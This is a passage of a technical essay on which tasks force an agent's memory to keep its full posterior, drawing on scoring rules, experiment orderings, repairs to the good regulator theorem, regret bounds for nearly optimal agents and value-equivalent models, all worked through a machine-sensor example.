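cells, where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the K cuts. To see why, let R(K, d) be the largest possible number of cells. The last cut is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the K − 1 earlier cuts divide it into at most R(K − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so R(K, d) = R(K − 1, d) + R(K − 1, d − 1). Starting from a single cell with no cuts, this recursion adds up to the sum above. With three states, ten two-action tasks make at most 56 cells. The tasks have 1,024 possible combinations of actions, but most of them are not optimal at any posterior.

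Suppose N different posteriors can occur. Each two-action task sorts them into two groups, so K tasks can distinguish at most 2^K of them. A separating set therefore needs at least log₂ N tasks.

If we can choose the tasks, N − 1 of them are always enough to distinguish N posteriors. We assign a number to each state so that no two posteriors give it the same expected value, which almost any choice of numbers achieves. We then order the posteriors by expected value and, for each neighbouring pair, choose a task in which the best action changes at a value between theirs. For the machine, the numbers could be repair costs: 0 if it is sound, 1 if it is worn and 2 if it is cracked. The expected cost is 0.3 after x1 or x2, 1.0 after x3 and 1.4 after x4. If a contractor offers to cover any repair for a fixed price of 0.65 in one task and 1.20 in another, an engineer has to distinguish all three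 posteriors to know when to accept.

With two states, a separating set needs exactly N − 1 two-action tasks. The posteriors lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each task sets one threshold on that line. A threshold can fall in only one of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring posteriors, so every gap needs its own task. With more states, one task can separate many pairs of neighbouring posteriors. The table shows the fewest two-action tasks that could be enough, given the bound on the number of cells.

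| Different posteriors | Two states | Three states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 99 | 14 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 45 | 10 |

The figures for three and ten states assume that the posteriors are conveniently placed, which they may not be. For example, if a sensor gives no information about whether an unsound machine is worn or cracked, all its posteriors lie on one line through the triangle. A cut can divide that line at only one point, so the agent's designer would again need N − 1 tasks.

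Finitely many tasks with finitely many actions can't distinguish every posterior in a continuum, because K tasks with m actions each have at most m^K combinations of best actions. Every reading from a continuous vibration sensor could lead to a different posterior, but an agent that is optimal in a finite list of tasks would only need to know which cell its posterior is in, where a cell is a set of posteriors with the same best actions. Cells can still be small, since with two states, tasks whose best actions change at probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 require the agent to know the probability to within 0.01, but not exactly.

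### One task with many actions

The number of tasks depends partly on how we group decisions. An agent that makes a single four-action decision about whether to run the machine and which part to order needs the same information as one that faces tasks A and B separately. Wang proves that, for any source of information, the value of the combined task is the weighted sum of the values of its component tasks. We can therefore combine K two-action tasks into one task with 2^K actions without changing what the agent has to remember.

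A single task with m actions can separate at most m posteriors, since each needs its own best action. To separate every possible posterior, a task needs infinitely many actions. One such task lets the agent report any probability distribution over the states and scores the report once the true state is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the distribution it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

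The Brier score is an example. We can write it as a penalty, the sum over the states of the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. If the agent reports r and the true state is t, the penalty is Σₛ r(s)² − 2r(t) + 1. Averaging over t with the agent's posterior q, and completing the square, gives an expected penalty of

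Σₛ (r(s) − q(s))² + 1 − Σₛ q(s)².

Only the first sum depends on the report, and it is zero only when r equals q. An agent that merges two different posteriors has to give the same report for both, so at least one report is wrong. For example, the best report when the fault light is on is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The posterior after x3 is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so the extra penalty is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and it is the same after x4. Together these readings occur half the time, so merging them adds 0.04 to the average penalty.

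The logarithmic score works similarly, with a penalty of −log₂ r(t). Reporting r instead of q adds Σₛ q(s) log₂(q(s)/r(s)) to the expected penalty, and this sum is again zero only when the report is correct. For the fault light, the extra penalty is 0.15 bits after x3 or x4 and averages about 0.075 bits overall.

Each of these scores therefore forms a separating set with one task. If only N posteriors can occur, it is enough to let the agent choose its report from those N distributions, scored by either rule, rather than from infinitely many.

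For forecasts of whether an event happens, a scoring rule is equivalent to a collection of two-action tasks. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows this for the Brier score. Suppose that, for each threshold θ between 0 and 1, an agent takes precautions if its forecast x is above θ. Its loss is 2θ if it takes precautions and the event doesn't happen, and 2(1 − θ) if it takes none and the event does. Over all thresholds, its total loss is ∫₀ˣ 2θ dθ = x² if the event doesn't happen and ∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)² if it does. These are the Brier scores for the two outcomes.

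Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper score for such an event is a weighted mixture of threshold tasks. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds that the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold. If a score had no weight between 0.3 and 0.5, an agent could merge all the probabilities in that range without lowering its score. Task A is an extreme case, with all its weight at 0.5. More generally, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows how to turn virtually any task into a proper scoring rule, by giving each reported distribution the payoff of the action that is best under it. The resulting rule need not be strictly proper. In task A, reporting 0.51 for "sound" gets the same score as reporting 0.99, because both lead the agent to run the machine.

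Two strictly proper scores can differ greatly in which errors they penalize most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, grows without limit near 0 and 1. Suppose an agent reports 0.01 for an event whose probability is 0.001, and 0.509 for one whose probability is 0.5. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, but the logarithmic score penalizes the first about 40 times as much as the second. An optimal agent needs the exact posterior under either score, but a nearly optimal one can be careless about rare events only under the Brier score.

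### Infinitely many tasks that require less

A set of tasks can be infinite without being separating. For example, each task might offer a choice between running the machine, which yields 1 only if it is sound, and stopping it, which yields a fixed c, with one task for every c between 0 and 1. To choose correctly in every task, the agent needs the exact probability that the machine is sound. But worn and cracked machines have the same payoffs in every task, so the agent can still merge x3 with x4, and one bit is enough.

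Tasks whose states and actions have a natural order have a subtler weakness. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that requiring one experiment to beat another in every task is too strong, and proposed comparing them only on monotone tasks. Under the definition most later work uses, a task is monotone if a higher action that is better than a lower one in some state is also better in every higher state. Choosing how much to spend on maintenance is usually monotone, because spending more becomes more worthwhile as the damage gets worse. The comparison applies to experiments with the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that higher readings always favour higher states over lower ones.

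Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, state Lehmann's order in terms of noise, making it easy to compare with Blackwell's. Blackwell's order uses garbling, which applies the same noise in every state. Lehmann's order, which covers monotone tasks, lets the noise depend on the state if it is more likely to produce high readings in low states than in high ones. Such noise can only weaken the association between readings and states.

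Blackwell's two tests show the difference. Across the three states, the good test is positive with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, and the poor test with probability 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. The poor test is not a garbling of the good one, but we can reproduce its probabilities by adding noise that depends on the state to the good test's result. We change a negative result to a positive one with probability 0.49 in the lowest state and 0.48 in the other two, and keep a positive result positive with probability 0.52 in every state. The final result is then positive with probability 0.49 in the lowest state, (0.48 + 0.52)/2 = 0.50 in the middle one and 0.52 in the highest. This noise meets Lehmann's condition, so the good test is at least as good as the poor one in every monotone task.

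The poor test is better only in tasks that are not monotone. Suppose the states are equally likely, and an agent can either act or do nothing. Acting earns 1 in the lowest and highest states and −2 in the middle state, so it is worthwhile at both extremes but not between them. With the good test, the expected payoff from acting is zero after either result, so the test is worthless. With the poor test, an agent that acts on a positive result earns (0.49 − 1.00 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.003.

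The two orders also rank some ordinary measuring instruments differently. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, compares a measurement whose error is spread evenly over plus or minus 1 with one whose error is spread evenly over plus or minus c, where c is above 1. The first is at least as good in every monotone task. In Blackwell's order, it is at least as good only if c is a whole number, because only then can adding independent noise to the first produce the second.

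Infinitely many monotone tasks require so little because they test only how well an experiment distinguishes two states at a time. In *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection*, Torgersen proves that comparing two such experiments on monotone tasks reduces to comparing them on each pair of states. With only two states, the orders of Lehmann and Blackwell coincide, as Cheng and Kim note. Adding tasks does not necessarily make the comparison stricter. In *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, Quah and Strulovici (2009) extended it to a wider class of payoffs, and an experiment that is better in Lehmann's order is better for these too.

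The set of all two-action tasks has a similar limitation. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) shows that, with more than two states, comparing experiments on these tasks is weaker than Blackwell's full comparison.

Yet both sets of tasks are separating. Two-action tasks are separating because a flat cut can separate any two points. For monotone tasks, take two different posteriors that both give every state some probability. They must give different odds for some pair of states. A bet on the higher state against the lower one, with negligible payoffs of the appropriate sign in all the other states, is monotone, and we can set the stakes so that the bet is worth taking under only one of the posteriors. So an agent whose only information is the sensor's reading must keep the whole posterior to be optimal in every monotone task.

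The weakness appears when the agent may have another source of information. An agent with the good test does at least as well in every monotone task as one with the poor test, but it can't necessarily reproduce the poor test's results. So we need to establish where an agent's information comes from before using its scores to infer what it knows.

It also matters whether one source must serve several monotone tasks at once. Wang gives an example with four states and two sources in which, for each monotone task, at least one of the sources is at least as good as a benchmark, but no fixed lottery over the two is as good as the benchmark in every task. The two requirements become equivalent if the agent must pick one source for a whole bundle of tasks, as it must when it fixes its memory before learning which task it faces.

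### Errors in counting tasks

A long list of tasks may contain very few cuts. Multiplying all of a task's payoffs by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the state, does not change the best actions. Even tasks with different cuts can be redundant. If stopping the machine earns a fixed c, the tasks with c = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all separate the same two posteriors, because the probability of "sound" is always either 0.2 or 0.8. The task with c = 0.9 does not separate them, since the agent should always stop. To measure the diversity of a list, we should count the pairs of posteriors that each new task separates for the first time.

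**Ties.** A program that returns only one best action for each posterior will hide ties. If it always picks the first in alphabetical order, it will return "bearing" for x1, and task B will seem to force a distinction between x1 and x4. Ties can be common. Li and Shen found them in the automatic scores for 90 of 176 situations. When they broke ties in a fixed order, the response with the best automatic score matched the one human raters scored best in only 51.1% of situations, but the full sets of best responses overlapped in 80.7%.

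A task that forces an optimal agent to distinguish two posteriors may have almost no effect on a nearly optimal one. Merging the posteriors adds an average regret equal to how often the task comes up, times how often the agent has one of those posteriors in it, times how much the agent then loses. If task B comes up once in every 1,000 tasks, merging x3 with x4 adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001 to the average regret per task. An agent whose average regret is 0.001 could easily have merged them. If the limit of 0.001 applied to each task separately, the agent would have to keep x3 and x4 apart however rarely task B came up, because merging them adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to its regret in that task.

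## When an agent's memory must hold the whole posterior

An optimal agent that faces a separating set of tasks can't merge any two posteriors in its memory. A much older and better-known theorem, as repaired by later authors, also depends on the range of tasks. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that whatever controls a system as successfully and as simply as possible must be a model of it. They inferred that designers of control systems must build models, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The original theorem seems to reach a stronger conclusion without mentioning a range of tasks, but its proof supports much less than Conant and Ashby claimed.

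### What the good regulator theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so the outcome is as predictable as it can be. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulators always respond to a given state with the same action, so R is a function of S.

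To see why, suppose that an engineer can see the true state of our machine. The engineer leaves sound machines alone and fits a new casing to cracked ones, but tosses a coin to decide whether to fit a new bearing to worn ones. Without the bearing, a worn machine breaks down. Machines then end up working with probability 0.875, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.54 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the engineer does better by always fitting the bearing, which reduces the entropy to zero. The same argument applies whenever a regulator makes a random choice that affects the outcome. An optimal regulator can still make random choices that don't affect the outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. So even on its own terms, the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, not "every good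 regulator" as in the paper's title.

The larger problem is that being a function of S is a very weak requirement. An engineer who scraps every machine also produces a perfectly predictable outcome. "Always scrap" is a function of the state, so this engineer counts as a good regulator and as a model of the machine, despite ignoring it. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to S. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the identity function, which merely repeats its input, would then be a "model" of the system, however complex the system is. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could make almost any such claim true by choosing among them.

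Wentworth first makes a small repair by letting the regulator see only an observation X, such as a sensor reading, and having it maximize its expected payoff. Readings with the same posterior have the same best actions, so the action of an optimal regulator with no needless variation is a function of the posterior. The regulator therefore behaves as if it computed the posterior and then forgot the reading, but it doesn't have to compute the posterior. In task A, the rule "run on x1 or x2, otherwise stop" is optimal and has no needless variation. The same is true of a constant policy in any task where one action is always best.

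### A memory that has to serve a task chosen later

Wentworth's main repair adds a delay between the observation and the decision:

1. The agent sees a reading X.
2. It stores a memory M, which is a function of X, and loses access to the reading itself.
3. A signal Y arrives and determines which task the agent faces.
4. The agent chooses an action on the basis of M and Y.

Two readings leave the same memory M if and only if they have the same posterior, provided that four conditions hold. The signal Y must be independent of the reading and the state. The tasks that Y can select must form a separating set, each with positive probability. The agent must play optimally in all of them. M must contain as little information as optimal play allows, which, when M is a function of the reading, means that it has the lowest entropy compatible with optimal play.

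**Different posteriors require different memories.** Suppose x and x′ had different posteriors but left the same memory. Y would sometimes select a task for which the best choice after x differs from the best choice after x′. The agent would have to choose the same way after both readings, so it would not be optimal.

**Equal posteriors require equal memories.** Suppose that x and x′ have the same posterior but leave different memories, m and m′. By the argument just given, every reading that leaves m or m′ has that same posterior. The agent could therefore merge m and m′ into one memory and act on it as it did on m. This would still be optimal, because each action has the same expected payoff after all of these readings. But merging two memories that both occur lowers the entropy, so the original memory was not as small as it could be.

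The memory and the posterior therefore determine each other. We can check this on the machine by flipping a fair coin to choose between tasks A and B after the agent has lost the reading.

| What the agent remembers | Bits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The raw reading | 1.985 | 0.575 |
| "x1 or x2", x3 or x4 | 1.5 | 0.575 |
| The fault light | 1 | 0.525 |
| The crack alarm | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.375 |

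The best achievable average is 0.575. The smallest memory that achieves it has three values, one for each posterior.

### What each condition contributes

An agent that doesn't have to be optimal can save memory. If it may fall short of the optimum by 0.05 on average, it can store only whether the fault light was on, which takes 1 bit and merges x3 with x4.

The delay matters because it stops the agent from tailoring its memory to the task. An agent that could look at the sensor again after learning its task would need no memory. If it learned the task first and acted later, it could remember just the chosen action, which takes 1 bit in task A and 0.81 bits in task B. In either case, its memory would not need to distinguish all three posteriors.

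Without a separating set of tasks, the agent can keep less than the posterior. If the coin always picked task A, one bit would be enough.

The requirement that the memory be as small as possible forces the agent to discard everything except the posterior. Without it, the agent could keep the raw reading and still play optimally. The other conditions force the agent to keep the posterior even without this requirement, which makes the theorem easier to apply, because few real agents minimize their memory.

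Y must also be uninformative about the state. Suppose each order for task B came with a mechanic's note naming the faulty part. The agent could then merge x3 with x4 without performing worse, even though task B separates their posteriors, because the note would supply the information lost in the merge.

Training a neural network resembles this setup. The training data arrive first, the network's weights are the memory, and a later input determines what the network has to do. To apply the theorem, we would have to specify which state of the world the data carry information about and check that the later inputs don't reveal it. Training also rarely produces optimal weights, let alone weights that use as little memory as optimal play allows, and we would have to account for that.

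Even when every condition holds, the labels in the memory are arbitrary, so only someone who knows which posterior each label stands for can recover the posterior from the memory. If the manufacturer replaced the sensor with one whose posterior after x3 was (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the agent could use the same three labels, and its memory would not show the change. To find the number 0.6, we would have to look at how the agent uses its labels.

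### Objections to the repaired theorem

**Ties.** Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that there is only one optimal policy. Tasks A and B violate this assumption, since an agent that has seen x1 can order either part in task B. Wentworth states that the conclusion holds without the assumption if one keeps track of sets of optimal strategies, and the proof above doesn't use the assumption. But when ties are allowed, two posteriors can have different sets of best actions without forcing the agent to distinguish them. In task B, the sets after x1, x3 and x4 are all different, yet an agent can still merge x1 with x3, so the theorem needs the strict definition of a separating set.

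*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent needs to predict only a policy's payoff, not the state that produces it. A model of the final state is enough to maximize expected payoff, but so is a smaller model of the payoff alone. On this view, model-free reinforcement learning works because an agent that can estimate the value of its policies doesn't also need a model of the environment. In a comment on the post, Wentworth fully endorsed this as a criticism of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" as a criticism of his own.

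The objection is right for a single task such as A, but it is much weaker when the tasks are separating. After x3, an agent that can predict its payoffs in both A and B expects 0.2 from running, 0.8 from stopping, and 0.6 and 0.2 from the two parts. These numbers include the probabilities of "sound", "worn" and "cracked", so the agent's model of payoffs is also a model of the state. The same holds for any separating set of tasks, because if two different posteriors gave every action the same expected payoff in every task, they would share all their best actions, and the set would not be separating.

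**Entropy and imperfect information.** Wentworth was unsure whether even the modest repair would hold if the regulator minimized entropy, as in the original theorem, instead of maximizing expected payoff. An agent can maximize expected payoff by considering each reading separately, but it can't minimize entropy that way. Suppose the agent's action after reading x3 always leads to a repaired machine, and its action after reading x4 always leads to a scrapped one. The outcome is certain after each reading but still varies overall, so the best action after x3 depends on what the agent does after x4.

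Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows that the result holds anyway. Suppose that after some reading a regulator takes one action with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture, in those proportions, of the distributions it would get by always taking the first action after that reading and by always taking the second. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. So at least one of the two fixed choices gives lower entropy than randomizing, unless the choice makes no difference to the distribution of outcomes. The same reasoning applies to two readings with the same posterior, because treating them differently amounts to randomizing between two actions. Harwood's proof allows the outcome to be partly random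 and does not require Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Harwood stresses that the result constrains a regulator's behaviour, and constrains its internal structure only in that the structure must produce that behaviour. The best response may still be the same for every reading. A commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates a temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't apply to it. Harwood accepted that the set-up is a toy model, but defended the use of entropy, arguing that making outcomes more predictable is often necessary, though not sufficient, for achieving a goal. For example, a thermostat that leaves a room equally likely to be at any temperature between −25°C and 75°C achieves an average of 25°C, but a better one keeps the room close to 25°C.

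Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model, including thermostats and needlessly complex regulators, but they use a different notion of model. They consider a deterministic agent and environment that interact over time, and a "good set" of combined states that an observer wants the pair to stay in. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, which is a non-empty subset of the good set that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can then list the environment states that the regulating set pairs with it, and treat that list as what the agent believes to be possible.

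Consider a thermostat that has two internal states, "on" and "off", and should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. After each minute, the thermostat switches on if the temperature is below 22°C and off otherwise. If it starts on with the room at 19, 20 or 21°C, or off with the room between 22 and 25°C, it will still be in one of these combinations a minute later, so they form a regulating set. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21°C. This interpretation is consistent, because if the thermostat is on and then detects at least 22°C, someone with that belief would conclude that the room is at exactly 22°C, which is one of the temperatures that go with "off".

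But the combinations "on at 21°C" and "off at 22°C" also form a regulating set by themselves. An observer who chose that set would credit the same thermostat with knowing the exact temperature. This is why Virgo and colleagues treat a model as an interpretation and not as a property of the system alone. Their own examples are a doorstop, which has a single state and so a "belief" that never changes, and a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Both regulate and have models in this sense. The theorem therefore accounts for successful controllers that have no apparent model, but it doesn't establish whether an agent's memory distinguishes two posteriors. We need tasks in which an agent that confuses them performs worse to establish that.

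### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Wentworth's theorem applies to agents that never choose a suboptimal action. Le Cam's theorem allows small losses, but only if the agent's regret is bounded in every task. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average, over whatever situations and tasks an evaluator chooses. He also allows the agent to act over time and to randomize.

Each task is a bet on a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may occur in the resulting observations, such as "open the casing and find a crack". Given a history h of past observations and actions, the agent predicts whether the event will occur. The actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if it was right. If the event has probability p given h, the best achievable chance of success is the larger of p and 1 − p. This equals 1/2 + m, where the margin m is the distance of p from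 1/2.

Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best achievable chance of success that the agent loses. An agent that gives the wrong answer with probability w reduces its chance of success by 2m for each unit of w, since the two answers succeed with probabilities 1/2 + m and 1/2 − m. Dividing by the best chance gives

regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

The factor 4m/(1 + 2m) increases with m, so it is at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) on any bet with a margin of at least γ. The agent therefore can't often give the wrong answer to such bets without incurring regret. For example, suppose an agent's average regret is 0.01 and half its bets have a margin of 0.25 or more. Since c(0.25) = 2/3, the agent gives the wrong answer to those bets at most 0.01/(0.5 × 2/3) = 3% of the time.

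Consider two histories that end in the same observation, so the agent can tell them apart only by memory. Suppose a test's event has probability at least 1/2 + γ after the first history and at most 1/2 − γ after the second. The better answer is then yes after the first and no after the second. If the agent aliases the histories, it answers yes with the same probability b after both, so it is wrong with probability 1 − b after the first and b after the second. These average 1/2 for any b, so the average regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2.

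Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of histories and a randomly chosen test have this form, with the agent aliasing the two histories. Nayebi's memory theorem is that

average regret ≥ q c(γ)/2.

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, the regret is at least 0.3 × (2/3)/2 = 0.1. An agent whose average regret is below 0.1 must therefore confuse such histories at a rate q below 0.3. If its regret is 0.01, q can be at most 0.03.

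We can apply this to the machine when yesterday's reading was x3 or x4 and today's display is blank. The agent bets on whether an inspection will find the machine worn. The probability that it is worn is 0.6 after x3 and 0.2 after x4, so we can set γ to 0.1. Since c(0.1) = 1/3, an agent that has forgotten which reading it saw has an average regret of at least 1/6 on this bet if the two readings are equally common. The bound is exact because such an agent does best by always answering no, which loses nothing after x4 and a third of its best chance of success after x3.

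Not every confusion between histories adds regret. If the event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after the other, the best answer is yes in both cases, so aliasing the histories adds no regret on this bet. An evaluator can also choose bets that are too easy. If the answer is nearly always yes, an agent that always answers yes has very low regret, like the engineer who scraps every machine. Nayebi therefore requires confident bets of both kinds to occur with at least some minimum probability.

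Averaging over many tests weakens the conclusion for the rare ones. Nayebi proves that if a block of tests makes up a fraction f of the total, the probability of a harmful confusion within that block is at most 2 × regret/(f c(γ)). With a regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.25, the limit is 0.06 for a block that makes up half of the tests. For a block that makes up 1%, the formula gives 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Nayebi calls this result informational modularity, but it concerns only which distinctions the memory keeps for each block, and a single undivided memory could keep them all.

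A related result covers agents that work under several regimes. Suppose cracks are common in machines from one factory and rare in those from another, so that an agent should make opposite bets after the same reading. An agent with low regret must then remember which factory the machine came from. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes clear that the claim is about function, not experience. The comparison is loose, because a note of the factory's name would also satisfy the theorem.

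### Distinguishing posteriors without disclosing them

So far, we have used bets to identify which histories an agent must keep apart. But Nayebi proves that, in general, perfect answers to every even bet do not determine the probabilities that go with those histories.

In his counterexample, a sealed machine is sound with probability r, which is more than one half, and otherwise cracked. From tomorrow on, every observation will show which it is, and nothing the agent does can affect this. An event defined on those observations can include both possibilities, neither, only "sound" or only "cracked", so its probability is 1, 0, r or 1 − r. The best answer to an even bet on the event is yes if it includes "sound" and no otherwise. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so an observer who offered an optimal agent every possible even bet would learn only that r is above one half.

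The remedy, as with the probability of "sound" earlier, is to vary a threshold and see where the agent switches. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ, the threshold. Nayebi uses K evenly spaced thresholds, at (k − 1/2)/K for k from 1 to K, and estimates the event's probability p as the probability that the agent chooses the event, averaged over the thresholds. For K = 10, the thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If p is 0.64, an optimal agent chooses the event at the six thresholds up to 0.55 and the ticket at the other four, so the estimate is 0.6.

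If the agent's average regret over the thresholds, histories and tests is at most δ, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

The second term comes from the gaps between thresholds. Even an optimal agent doesn't reveal where in a gap p lies, and p can be up to 1/(2K) away from the estimate. The first term comes from the agent's mistakes. If an agent switches from the event to the ticket at p̂ instead of p, it loses |λ − p| at each threshold λ between the two. These losses grow steadily from zero to |p̂ − p|, so with closely spaced thresholds they add up to the area of a triangle, (p̂ − p)²/2. A regret of δ therefore allows a squared error of about 2δ. Spreading the mistakes over other thresholds would add more regret for the same error.

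| Thresholds | Average regret | Limit on mean squared error | Square root of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.14 |

A single threshold at 0.5 is the even bet again, and the limit on the estimate's error is then too high to guarantee almost anything. With ten thresholds and an optimal agent, the estimate is accurate to about 0.05. But a regret of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.15, and using 100 thresholds instead of ten hardly lowers it. An evaluator can therefore learn an agent's probabilities precisely only if the agent is very good at the bets, because asking more questions doesn't make up for the agent's mistakes.

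An agent that is optimal in tasks A and B must distinguish all three posteriors of the machine in memory, but an observer can't determine their values from its behaviour. After x3 the agent stops the machine and orders a bearing. The observer can conclude that "sound" has a probability of at most 0.5 and that "worn" is at least as likely as "cracked". Both the true posterior, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) meet these conditions. If the agent also answered ten threshold bets on "worn" and ten on "cracked" optimally, the observer could determine both probabilities to within 0.05, and hence the probability of "sound" to within 0.1.

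Three labels in the agent's memory are still enough for this, because the rule that turns a label and a bet into an answer encodes the values, specifically in the threshold at which the answer changes. Disclosure therefore implies distinction, but not the reverse.

Threshold bets reveal the agent's predictions of future observations, but only for the tests the evaluator uses. If no sequence of actions could show whether a machine was worn or cracked, low regret would not require the agent to distinguish the two. Nayebi also gives conditions for recovering the rule by which predictions change at each step. There must be a finite list of core tests whose probabilities determine those of all other tests, and each new action and observation must change the core probabilities by a fixed linear rule. An evaluator can then estimate the rule from threshold bets on the core tests and on the same tests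 delayed by one step. This requires placing the agent in enough different situations to tell the core tests apart, so Nayebi expects it to be practical mainly in restricted settings that the evaluator can reset.

### When two agents must have the same memory

If a set of tasks determines what a minimal memory contains, two agents with minimal memories for the same tasks should have equivalent memories. In the exact case, this follows from Wentworth's theorem, since both memories are equivalent to the posterior. Nayebi proves a version of this result for agents whose regret on even bets tends to zero.

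For each history, Nayebi lists the answer that each test calls for: "yes" if the event's probability is at least 1/2 + γ, "no" if it is at most 1/2 − γ, and "undecided" in between. A memory is minimal if it merges all histories with the same list. He also assumes that for any two histories with different lists, some test in the evaluation calls for "yes" on one and "no" on the other. Low regret then forces each agent to separate histories with different lists, and minimality forces it to merge the rest. The two agents' memories therefore divide the histories in the same way and differ only in their labels.

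The theorem assumes that any two different lists have opposite answers on at least one test, which is a stronger condition than being different. Suppose the tests are inspections for "sound", "worn" and "cracked". With γ = 0.1, the lists are (yes, no, no) after x1 or x2, (no, yes, no) after x3 and (no, no, yes) after x4. Each pair of different lists has a test with opposite answers, so two agents with minimal memories must both have three labels. With γ = 0.2, a probability of 0.6 no longer counts as confident. The lists after x3 and x4 become (no, undecided, no) and (no, no, undecided). These differ but have no opposite answers, so the theorem doesn't apply.

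Nayebi connects this result to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that different AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The result offers one possible reason for convergence, but only between agents that have mastered the same tests and retain nothing else. The translation between agents can also be any relabelling. Two networks could therefore satisfy the theorem but encode the same distinctions so differently that researchers comparing their internal activity, for instance with linear maps, would find little resemblance.

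## What a narrow set of tasks lets an agent leave out

A memory that distinguishes every posterior describes only the machine's present state. An agent that acts day after day can also use the transition function, and a narrow set of tasks may let it leave out much of that too. To isolate this, suppose the engineer can see each morning whether the machine is sound, worn or cracked. As before, a day of running cracks a worn machine with probability 0.1, and nothing else changes its state. Task A comes up every day, so the engineer earns 1 for running a sound machine or stopping an unsound one. The best policy is to run the machine when it is sound and stop it otherwise, which the engineer can do without knowing the probability that a worn machine cracks.

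### Models that only have to get the values right

The value of a policy in a state is the total reward it can expect from there, where a reward t days away counts γ^t times as much as one today. With γ = 0.9, earning 1 every day has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A model consists of a reward r(s, a) and a transition function p(s′ | s, a). For a policy π and any function v of the state, the Bellman operator adds the first day's reward to the discounted average of v on the next day:

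The Bellman operator for a policy π is T_π v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], where the inner sum is over s′.

Repeatedly applying the Bellman operator for π to any starting function gives results that approach v_π, the value function of π. A planner that evaluates policies this way uses the transition function only to average other functions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a model as value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if the model's Bellman operator gives the same result as the environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

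In this example, the set of functions consists of the task A value functions for two policies, "always run" and "always stop". Their values for sound, worn and cracked machines are (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10). A model with the right rewards only has to average these functions correctly, which fixes the probability that the machine will be sound tomorrow but not how the remaining probability divides between worn and cracked. An acceptable model can have a worn machine crack with probability 0.7 when run, or a cracked machine become merely worn when left idle. Four probabilities are free, one for each combination of a worn or cracked machine with running or stopping.

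Each policy or function we add gives the model more equations to satisfy, so the class of acceptable models can shrink but never grow. Some additions change nothing. A policy's effect in a state is a weighted average of the effects of its actions, so "always run" and "always stop" already cover every policy. Adding a linear combination of functions already in the set changes nothing either. The class does shrink if we add the value function of the policy that runs the machine until it cracks and then stops it. Under this policy, a worn machine earns nothing until it cracks, so the values are (10, 4.74, 10). Adding this function fixes all four free probabilities, leaving only the true transition function. Any other function that gives worn and cracked machines different values would do the same, such as a value function from a task that rewards one more than the other.

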